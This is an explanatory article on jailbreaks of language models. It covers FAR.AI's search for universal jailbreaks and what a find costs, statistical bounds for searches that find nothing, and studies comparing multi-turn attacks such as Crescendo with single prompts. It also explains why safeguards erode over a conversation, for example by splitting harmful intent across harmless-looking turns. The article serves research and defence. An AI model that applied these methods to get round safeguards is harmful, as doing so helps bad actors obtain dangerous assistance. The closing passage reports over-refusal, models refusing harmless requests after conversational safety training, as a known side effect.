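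The results only partly show how the two resistant systems withstand jailbreaks. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request before Claude Fable 5 could reply. OpenAI's blocked most plain requests about biology and cyber, but fewer than 3% of those about chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, so something else must have protected it there, such as its refusal training or a later screen. Reasoning effort cannot explain why these two systems were more resistant, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and the team ran the first stage with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and the other two models at high.

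Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of its predecessor's universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had as many or more in every other domain when the expert chose the combinations. An index that the security company F5 publishes through F5 Labs shows a similar decline. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gives Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20 for August 2026, the lowest on the leaderboard, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3 and 98.01 for Claude Fable 5. The later Grok 4.7 scores 93.31 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. A model's score changes a little from month to month, but a rise this large probably reflects a real improvement.

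### What a find costs

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks that search found, so the total was about $3,700. The total for Gemini 3.1 Pro was about $5,000. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. It also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report contradicts this, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

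An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what the first one would cost. They imagined someone who screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the survivors on about 100. That is roughly how many it takes to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with the usual statistical safeguards. In simplified form, their estimate is

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{redundancy}$$

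In the four domains where the models failed, the attacker's estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without screening, the attacker would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. When the team varied the main assumptions, the dollar amounts changed considerably, but the order of the models stayed the same.

The last factor in the formula corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, ignoring techniques common to all candidates. If $n$ equally reliable jailbreaks all overlap with one another by the same amount $\rho$, their effective number is

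$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of one half count as 1.8, and finding more of the same kind would never raise the effective number above 2. The redundancy factor for the ten is 10 divided by 1.8, or about 5.5, so the estimated cost is about 5.5 times the cost for ten unrelated jailbreaks.

This correction is hard to justify for an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's pool, because the chance that the next draw works depends on how many combinations in the pool work, not on how similar they are. It makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of techniques, who may lack the one that all ten successes share. The 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are combinations of techniques, and they could exploit far fewer separate weaknesses.

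All of these figures cover only what the model's provider charges for the queries, not the work of collecting the techniques and building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues present them as a relative measure of difficulty, not the price a real attacker would pay. The figures also leave out the risk of losing an account. On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was universal, so an attacker who tested each one on 40 requests would send around 640 harmful requests to find the first universal combination. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would send over 2,000, which would give account monitoring a chance to catch the search.

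Developers have begun to consider ease of discovery when rating how serious a jailbreak is. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it is one of four scores in a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The average cost of finding a jailbreak would be a natural way to measure it, provided that everyone calculated that cost for the same search.

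### What a search that finds nothing shows

Random search found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 draws. That does not mean that the share of universal jailbreaks in the pool is zero. If the share is $r$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

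Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 draws, it gives 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.3%. The shares on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 6.3% and 1.8%, so the difference between the two pairs of models is much too large to be due to chance.

A share of 0.3% may still be a lot of jailbreaks. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so if each were equally likely to come up, 0.3% would be more than 300,000. The bound also applies only to universal jailbreaks, as scored by FAR.AI's judge, on the model versions running in one week of July. A combination that works on half the requests in a domain would not count, though it might be enough for an attacker with one particular question.

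The figure of $14,200 comes from the same rule. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks from which to calculate an average cost, so they assumed three, which gives a lower bound. This bound depends on how much they tested. It would have roughly doubled, with the same models, if they had drawn twice as many combinations and still found nothing. It also applies only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 draws.

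No such calculation is possible for the 500 guided combinations, because the red-teamer did not choose them at random. Most of them were universal on Grok 4.5, but none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those two systems resist techniques that an experienced person would try early.

None of this applies to attacks outside the pool. On its *News* page, FAR.AI summarises a 2025 experiment on a layered defence in which conventional attacks never succeeded, while a new attack designed for such layers succeeded 71% of the time. The rule of three would have given a correct, low upper bound on the conventional attacks' success rate, but that bound would not have helped predict the new attack's.

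### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which accounts for this asymmetry between finding a jailbreak and finding none. To meet Version 1.0, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the listed techniques can reliably get operational help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails is behind the state of the art, because several companies already use publicly described defences that would have prevented the failure. They do not claim that a model that passes is secure.

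Resisting all 1,500 combinations is clearly possible, since two companies did it. It is less certain that this takes little work, because FAR.AI itself attributes the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The standard also doesn't measure how many harmless requests a developer would have to block to meet it, so a company could pass by refusing to discuss chemistry at all.

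A shared minimum standard would still be useful. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's standard offers a way to do this for a limited set of attacks. Its main weakness is that developers can train against a published list of techniques, so the list will have to change for a pass to remain meaningful.

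The July results are also becoming dated. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has tested newer models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, single attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI again did better, with rates of 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But these rates are averages over many attacks, so a rate of 1.4% could come from one jailbreak that nearly always works among many that never do, or from many that occasionally work. Only a jailbreak that nearly always works would meet FAR.AI's definition of universal.

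### Automated and human discovery

Automation's clearest advantage is coverage. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts written by people. FAR.AI's toolkit sent several hundred thousand, and it can send the same set again whenever a company releases a new model. People can match these numbers only in large competitions. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, says that more than 23,000 people have joined its red-teaming community. For one group of 26 models, its tracker shows that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded. The results of a test that relies on a few people may therefore depend as much on who those people are as on the model.

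Human attackers are more likely than automated methods to find something new. Recombination starts from techniques that people have already invented and shared, and Gray Swan likewise takes attacks for its benchmarks from its competitions. Attacker models can write inputs unlike any in a published collection, but those inputs may not reveal a strategy that works on other requests and models.

An older comparison suggests that automated search can miss many jailbreaks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested human attackers on defences against which automated attacks had reported success rates below 10%. The human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the requests. However, they could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had a single turn, so the gap cannot be attributed to human ingenuity alone. The automated attacks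 also date from 2024.

The main cost of finding jailbreaks by hand is skilled labour. Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. His team eventually broke every system it tested. If an expert costs $100 an hour, seven hours cost $700. Random search is cheaper on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it costs at least $14,200 on average. The comparison is rough because Davies's figures are for earlier models. It suggests that random search is good value mainly against weak safeguards, and that a skilled person, or a search that learns from replies, may be better value against strong ones.

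Duplicates inflate counts of jailbreaks found by people as well as by programs. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about a month-long competition to make AI agents break their rules, reports 60,000 violations, many from prompt injections, in about two million attempts. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on another, depending on the model, so adding up successes across models would count some attacks more than once. A program that assembles jailbreaks from labelled parts records which parts each one contains, so researchers can calculate the overlap directly. Someone has to read human-written prompts first and decide which ones use the same trick.

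## Does a conversation succeed more often than a single prompt?

Studies usually find that jailbreaks spread over several turns succeed more often than single prompts, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. Most of these studies also changed something besides the number of turns, though, and some allowed several attempts with a conversation but only one with a single prompt.

In the museum, the chatbot gave away the hiding place in reply to Tom's sixth message. His five earlier messages may have made it more likely to answer. But perhaps each message had some chance of working on its own, and Tom sent six. In that case, Mia could have done equally well by asking six times, each in a new window. She could still have read each refusal before wording her next question, as Tom did. The conversation itself has an effect only if having the earlier messages in its input makes the chatbot more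 likely to answer.

Published results rarely let us tell these explanations apart. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for studying the components of multi-turn attacks, notes that researchers usually package an attack as a complete pipeline that determines what to send and when to retry, change direction or stop. If one pipeline beats another, it may have better prompts, better rules for reacting to replies, or just a larger search budget. Comparisons between conversations and single prompts have the same problem.

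### Evidence for a large gap

Much of the interest in multi-turn attacks goes back to Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024. The attack starts with harmless messages and gradually steers the model towards harmful topics. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* that such an attack does not fit well into a single prompt. This makes it hard to tell how much the use of several turns contributes to its success.

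Li and colleagues found success rates of under 10% for automated single prompts and over 70% for human conversations. That gap could come from the attackers' skill as well as the number of turns. The attack budgets also differed. The team's published collection contains 537 multi-turn jailbreaks with 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 prompts per jailbreak. To isolate the effect of turns, the team would have had to limit the same people to one message per conversation and measure how far their success rate fell.

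Extra messages alone probably do not explain this gap. Five independent tries with a 10% chance each would succeed on at most 41% of requests, and passing 70% would take about twelve. Some of the human attackers may have sent that many, since the average covers only the jailbreaks in the collection, not conversations that failed. But it seems more likely that the attackers wrote better messages, made good use of the replies, or benefited from the conversation itself, though the study cannot show which.

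*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing conversations and single prompts on the same harmful requests. The dataset has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 requests. Attacker models wrote most of the scripts, and the researchers kept training these models on the scripts that worked. Another attacker model, ADV-LLM, wrote the single-turn prompts. The conversations succeeded more often on the first try, and the gap grew with the number of turns.

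The scripts were fixed in advance, so the result cannot be due to the attacker learning from the target's replies. But different models wrote the prompts for the two formats, and Song's team kept only conversation scripts that had already succeeded often enough against a group of test models. The team also had another model strengthen borderline scripts. If the single-turn prompts did not face a similar test, the conversations would have had an advantage even if the number of turns made no difference.

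Selection also affects the study's most striking figure, an increase of up to 44.8% when requests in certain categories got six turns instead of one. The researchers chose the five categories where single-turn prompts had done worst. Some of those low scores may have been due to chance, or to subjects that ADV-LLM handled badly. A second batch of single prompts from another source would probably have done better in the same categories, so part of the increase may not be due to the extra turns.

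The quality of scripted conversations seems to matter at least as much as their length. Song and colleagues ran MultiBreak and four older collections of conversations against Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with the classifier Llama Guard as one of the judges. People agreed with Llama Guard on 93% of a sample of this model's replies. The first-try success rates were 6% for CoSafe, 7% for RedQueen, 12% for SafeDialBench, 49% for the human conversations from Li's study and 68% for MultiBreak. MultiBreak had the highest rate even though its conversations have at most six turns, while SafeDialBench's have three to ten. A researcher who compared a good single prompt with one of the weaker collections could easily conclude that conversation makes jailbreaks less effective.

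On other targets, the choice of judge made a large difference. MultiBreak's first-try success rate against a small DeepSeek model was 83% when Llama Guard judged the replies and 27% when GPT-4o-mini did. People who checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 13% of them. All of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were successes it had missed, so Llama Guard's figure was probably closer to the truth, although Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies in the sample. If a judge misses more successes in one format than in the other, it can create a gap between conversations and single prompts or hide a real one.

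### How much extra tries can explain

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, had one language model attack another over a limited number of turns. Whenever a message failed, the attacker read the reply and sent a new version in the same conversation. It stopped at the first success or when it ran out of turns. They report a success rate of up to 86%, on Llama 3.1-8B, and an increase of up to 51% over single-turn attacks. If both figures refer to the same model and the 51% means percentage points, the first message alone succeeded on 35% of the requests.

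Under these rules, the multi-turn rate cannot be lower than the single-turn rate, because a success on the first message counts towards both. What matters is how much of the increase comes simply from sending more messages. If each one has an independent 35% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives, for five messages,

$$1-(1-0.35)^5 = 1-0.65^5 \approx 0.88$$

This is slightly more than the 86% that Reddy and colleagues report. An attack limited to five turns could therefore have reached their result even if the target had processed each message without access to the earlier ones. The 51-point increase does not by itself show that conversation has any effect.

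It does not rule out an effect either. The 88% is an upper bound, because some requests are harder than others. If each message had a 70% chance of success on half of the requests and no chance on the other half, the average would still be 35%, but five messages would succeed on only about 50% of the requests. If AutoAdv's requests were like this, most of the successes that raised its rate from 50% to 86% would have been on requests where plain repetition could never have worked.

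Song and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sending each scripted conversation up to ten times without changing the wording. The table shows the five cases in which the first try succeeded between 34% and 41% of the time, close to the presumed 35% for AutoAdv's first message. The last column is the upper bound from the formula.

| Collection | Target model | Judge | One try | Five tries | Upper bound |
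|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 56.4% | 87.5% |
| RedQueen | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 78.1% | 91.1% |
| Human conversations | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama Guard | 40.1% | 60.1% | 92.3% |
| Human conversations | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama Guard | 40.2% | 50.0% | 92.4% |
| SafeDialBench | Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 40.5% | 63.4% | 92.5% |

Five tries fell 13 to 42 points short of the upper bound in every case. This suggests that sending the same text five times would not have been enough to take AutoAdv from 35% to 86%. The comparison is loose because the requests, targets and judges were mostly different.

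Something besides the conversation could have made that other contribution. AutoAdv's attacker reworded its message after each failure, and a new wording can succeed where repeating the old one would not. It also kept a record of strategies that had worked on earlier requests. Mia could do both in separate windows, and so could a search method such as PAIR. The judge may also have contributed. It graded the reply at every turn until it recorded a success, so its false positives would accumulate over turns as they do over attempts. If Reddy and colleagues had also sent each rewritten message in a new conversation, the difference between the two success rates would have shown what the conversation history added.

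### The same content in both formats

Gibbs and colleagues removed most of these complications by testing the same content in both formats. They disguised each harmful request with a simple code and put all the instructions into one prompt. For the multi-turn version, they split that prompt into pieces that each looked harmless alone. The attacker could not adapt later pieces to the model's replies. They tested 382 of these attacks on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, labelled the replies by hand and excluded the ambiguous ones.

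The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%. The 3.1-point difference is about 12 attacks out of 382 and could easily be due to chance. Among only the attacks that the model understood, the rates were 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% for conversations. This gap is wider but harder to interpret, because the format may affect whether a model understands an attack, in which case the two rates cover somewhat different sets of attacks.

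The models also differed in which format they resisted better. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation, and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the attacks worked only as a single prompt. GPT-3.5 often failed to understand the attacks in either format, so it may have had particular trouble combining the parts of an attack spread over several turns.

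Gibbs and colleagues define "prompting structure asymmetry" as the share of successful attacks that worked in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, it is 50%, the sum of 41.7% for one format and 8.3% for the other. This figure probably rests on few cases, because the team tested an average of only about 48 attacks per model. For example, if twelve attacks succeeded, five and one of them would give these percentages.

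Some attacks would work in only one format even if the format made no difference, because a model whose output is partly random may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. Suppose each attack has a 50% chance of success in each format. It then has a 50% chance of working in exactly one format and a 75% chance of working in at least one, so two thirds of the successful attacks would seem to depend on the format. Sending each version twice would show how often a model changes its answer when the format stays the same.

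On Claude 3 Opus, five times as many attacks worked only as a conversation as worked only as a single prompt, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the direction of the difference. A developer who tested that model only with single prompts would have missed a large share of the attacks that worked. The results for GPT-3.5 suggest that testing only with conversations can also miss attacks.

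The small average difference is not a good estimate of what a skilled attacker gains from conversation. Gibbs and colleagues measured the effect of cutting a fixed text into pieces, whereas Li's human attackers could read each reply and change course. The models in the 2024 comparison are also several generations old, and all the attacks used the same type of disguise.

Researchers can also condense a successful conversation into one prompt. *M2S* (2025) proposes this mainly because conversations written by human experts, which often get past strong defences, take a lot of time to produce. Single prompts are easy to send in large numbers, but each is less likely to succeed. If a condensed prompt works as well as the original conversation, the target did not need to receive the content one message at a time. The conversation may still have helped the attacker, who might not have known what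 to put in the prompt without seeing the earlier replies.

### Frontier models in 2026

In May 2026, Cisco, which sells AI security products, published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. They argue that common safety benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers because these benchmarks use only single prompts. One of them, AILuminate, has more than 43,000 prompts, all of them single-turn.

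Multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often than single prompts on several models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. But multi-turn attacks succeeded less often on all three of Amazon's Nova models. On Nova Lite, the success rate was 34.74 percentage points lower.

The success rate against Amazon's model was 35 points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. It could hardly have fallen that far if the attacker had opened with the same prompts as in the single-turn test and continued only after a failure, so the multi-turn attacks must have started differently or asked for different things. Since the other models faced the same two tests, some of Gemini's 55-point increase may also come from a difference in content.

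The subject of the requests may be part of the explanation. Conley and Chang found that single-turn failures were concentrated in a few types of content, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model with weak safeguards in those areas would look worse in whichever test contained more such requests. Conley and Chang describe their approach as "comparative rather than causal". They compared a fixed list of prompts with an attacker who could adapt, which is a reasonable way to find weaknesses but cannot isolate the effect of using multiple turns.

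The study's multi-turn rate is also unusual because it measures the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations. The study counts 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. If an attacker needs only one success, the share of conversations that produced something harmful could be considerably higher. Counting by conversation could therefore widen the gap for Gemini and narrow or even reverse it for Amazon's models.

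The target model's settings can affect the success rate as much as the attack's format does. Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast twice, changing only whether reasoning was on. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time without reasoning and 43.47% with it. They tested all the models without the system prompts and content filters that a company might add to a product, so the success rates may not apply to the products people use. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

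According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones. Chang told the site that "real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal", which is a good reason to test conversations. A company choosing a model may not care whether a persistent attacker succeeds because of the conversation or because of the extra tries. But an attacker who is refused can also start a new conversation, so a test that allows persistence only within a conversation will underestimate how often repeated single prompts can succeed.

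Results for newer models do not show whether conversations succeed more often than single prompts. In December 2026, the news site iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reported that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse "weaken under sustained pressure", according to Gray Swan's newly launched Frontier Hazard Tracker. The article gave no figures and did not say whether the pressure came from longer conversations or more attempts. Gray Swan's press release for the launch does not mention the finding.

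The likelier meaning seems to be more attempts, judging by how Gray Swan presents its scores. Its scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break "within one attempt", which suggests that the company also considers larger numbers of attempts. iAfrica reports that the tracker's prompt-injection results give the chance that a model is compromised within 15 attacks. This evidence is not conclusive. The misuse scores also pool single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, so they cannot show which succeeded more often.

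If sustained pressure does mean more attempts, the safeguards may be no weaker against any single attempt. Even with the same chance on every attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's rates of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons would rise to as much as 19% and 36% over 15 attempts.

Gray Swan also defines "attempt" differently in its public competitions, counting every user message as one. By this method, Tom's conversation has a success rate of one in six, whereas counting whole conversations would give a rate of 100%. Neither figure shows whether his first five messages helped.

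The competition records could provide better evidence than any published comparison. Gray Swan has collected 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024. Someone with access to the individual messages could compare how often the same participants succeeded against the same model with an opening message and with a later one. Participants who reach a sixth message have usually failed five times, often on a difficult request, so a simple comparison would understate any benefit from conversation. Accounting for the request would avoid much of that bias.

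## Why might safeguards weaken over a conversation, and what counters it?

If Tom's first five messages did help him get the hiding place out of the museum's chatbot, they could have helped in several ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. He may have split his question into parts that each looked harmless. The chatbot's own earlier answers may have made the next one more likely. The museum may have trained it only on examples of children asking for the location outright. Or Tom may have learned from its answers how to word his next question.

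### Harmful intent spread over several messages

A classifier that reads one message at a time can't block a harmful plan if no single message reveals it. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, split each task into steps and tested several classifiers on them. Given only the first step, no classifier flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and the three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%.

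The classifiers did better when they saw the whole task, but even the best one missed almost three quarters of the tasks, so splitting is only part of the problem. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, and the researchers suspect that the classifiers' training data contained too little of this kind of harm.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect inside the target model. A model computes a long list of numbers for each word it processes. The team trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a word belonged to a harmful reply. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on held-out words from single exchanges. For five successful Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B, the team then kept the final harmful reply the same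 and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it.

The more turns the model received, the fewer words of the reply the probes classified as harmful. In most of the attacks, the sharpest drop came from adding one earlier turn. When the team replaced the conversation with a plain harmful request, the share classified as harmful rose again. A gradual attack may therefore work because no message moves the model out of the state it is in during harmless conversations. However, the team acknowledges that the probes were trained only on single exchanges, so their results may reflect some other difference between a single exchange and a conversation.

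An earlier turn does not always have much effect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put one harmless question on the same topic, and the model's answer, before each harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal still appeared for 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the earlier exchange.

### The model's own earlier replies

A model receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, as input each time it answers. If it has made a small concession, a larger one may be a more natural continuation than a refusal.

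Bullwinkel's team tested this in two ways. First, they put the whole conversation into a single user message, so nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The probes gave nearly identical results and the attacks generally still worked, so it seems to matter little who wrote the text. Second, they stopped the model from using the earlier replies. In some attacks, the probes then classified more of the final reply as harmful, but in others little changed. The model's replies therefore contribute to some attacks, while others depend mainly on the user's messages.

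In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer conversations. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, another copy answered, and Llama Guard 4 judged whether each reply was safe. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

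Extra tries cannot explain this decline. They increase the chance that at least one reply is harmful, but each of these figures is the share of safe replies at a single point in the conversation. That share would stay level if every message were equally likely to get a harmful reply. The user's messages didn't become more openly harmful either, since Llama Guard rated more of them as safe as the conversations went on.

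This is better evidence that conversation history has an effect than most comparisons with single prompts. But the simulated user could have become better at wording requests indirectly, which would also make its messages look safer. The judge could also be the cause, because a classifier that has read fifty turns of pressure may rate a reply as worse. Salmani and Lewis say that they have not isolated the cause and that two requests cannot show how common the decline is.

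### Safety training on single exchanges

Developers do most safety training on single exchanges, and what a model learns from these may not carry over to longer conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The defence's developers had found that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against it only 3.8% of the time on average. An automated version of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 54.2% of the time when Bullwinkel's team ran it against the same model, and 64.2% against the version without circuit breakers.

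The 54.2% and the 3.8% are not directly comparable, because each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and go back to replace a message up to ten times, and the judge sometimes misapplied the team's criteria. But both versions of the model faced the same attack, budget and judge, and the defence lowered the attack's success rate by only ten percentage points.

Strengthening safeguards against multi-turn attacks may not require training on conversations. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model on single exchanges and tests it on multi-turn attacks. It also cites evidence that attackers can get much of the advantage of a multi-turn attack by varying a single prompt. If so, some failures that seem to come from a lack of multi-turn training may instead come from weak safeguards against single prompts.

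### What the attacker learns from the replies

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, divides a multi-turn attack into five modules. The evaluation function is the judge. The strategy sets the overall plan, and prompt generation writes each message. Refinement rewrites a message that failed, and flow control determines whether to continue, retry, start over or stop. The researchers rebuilt five published attacks from these modules so that they could replace one module without changing the others. They tested the attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench.

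The researchers first checked how much the budget and the judge affected the results. Each attack's original setup allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, counting retries and restarts. The small budget allowed 10, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Both limited conversations to five turns. The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows average success rates on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models.

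| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

Crescendo ranked fourth under the original conditions and first when all the attacks had the same small budget and the same three judges. The smaller budget affected ActorBreaker most, cutting its success rate by more than half. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell only slightly with the smaller budget, but by 66 points when the judge changed. It scored more than twice as high with its own judge as with Chain of Attack's, although both judges are fairly lenient with other attacks. The researchers suspect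 that a judge designed alongside an attack may overstate that attack's success.

The last column allows a fairer comparison, but its figures may not be more accurate. Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, and GPT-4o was also one of the targets.

The researchers then replaced Crescendo's modules one at a time in attacks on GPT-4o, with up to 20 exchanges. Prompt generation made the biggest difference, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, whereas the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Their prompt generation may therefore be better because it adapts to replies, but the five attacks also differ in other ways. The researchers could have tested this by hiding the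 replies from the model that writes Crescendo's messages.

Another experiment roughly measured these effects by combining Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control and testing the result on 21 models. The combination succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 55% for Crescendo and 51% for X-Teaming. Adding refinement and flow control to Crescendo therefore raised the success rate by about 16 points, and replacing X-Teaming's way of planning and writing messages with Crescendo's raised it by about 20. The benefit depends on the target. Crescendo alone did better than the combination on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

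After enough attempts, repeating a single strategy worked about as well as trying many. The researchers ran the attack up to 15 times on each request, either with a new X-Teaming strategy each time or with Crescendo's single strategy and some randomness in the wording. Crescendo's strategy reached a high success rate within a few runs.

None of these experiments compares a conversation with separate prompts, so they do not show that conversation itself weakens safeguards.

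### After the first harmful answer

A safeguard that fails once may still recover later in the conversation. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, using 14 open-weight models and Claude 3 Sonnet. They used four methods to attack each model with the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set, then asked further questions in the same conversation.

If the first attack had succeeded and the next question was about the same topic, the models gave another harmful answer 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the attack method. Koala 7B did so at least 80% of the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet at most 18%. The Claude figures probably rest on few conversations, because the team had developed the attacks on another model and few are likely to have worked on Claude. Still, a model that gives one harmful answer clearly does not always give another.

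Claude 3 Sonnet itself judged these answers. On 100 examples, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Yang and colleagues also followed each attack with ten unrelated harmful questions, whether or not the attack had succeeded. The models answered 20% to 29% of these on average. The team suggests that a jailbroken model may become willing to answer any harmful question. However, in about 10% of cases, the first attack failed but the model still answered the unrelated question. If that figure is a share of all the unrelated questions, roughly a third to a half of the answers came in conversations where the attack had failed. Asking the same questions in a new conversation would have shown how many the models answer without an earlier attack.

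About 9% to 12% of requests failed when attacked directly but succeeded as an unrelated follow-up to another attack, which the team calls a "free lunch" for the attacker. But each request seems to have been tried as a follow-up about ten times, so extra tries may explain some of the gain. The gain almost doubled when the team raised the number of follow-ups per attack from 10 to 200, which is also what extra tries would produce.

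In longer conversations with two Llama 2 models, 3% to 4% of unrelated questions succeeded on the second turn, but 67% to 80% succeeded on turns three to five. This large jump is probably due to selection, because the later figures seem to cover only conversations in which the model had already answered on the second turn.

### Safety training on conversations

Developers can add multi-turn attacks to the safety training data. *X-Teaming* (2025), which introduced the attack of the same name, describes how to turn successful attacks into training examples. A language model replaces the harmful answer with a refusal that fits the rest of the conversation, and developers then fine-tune the target model on the corrected conversation. This is a form of patching from examples in which each example is a whole conversation.

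Correcting only the last reply may be too late, since the model has often made concessions by then. *MUSE* (2025) therefore also trains the model on risky turns in the middle of a conversation. It uses preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one.

The main danger of fine-tuning on multi-turn attacks is over-refusal. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) warns that developers usually have to mix in helpful conversations carefully, or the model will start refusing harmless requests. It criticises existing methods for not identifying which turn made the conversation dangerous. If a museum trained its chatbot only on conversations like Tom's, the chatbot might refuse to give hints after the third question.

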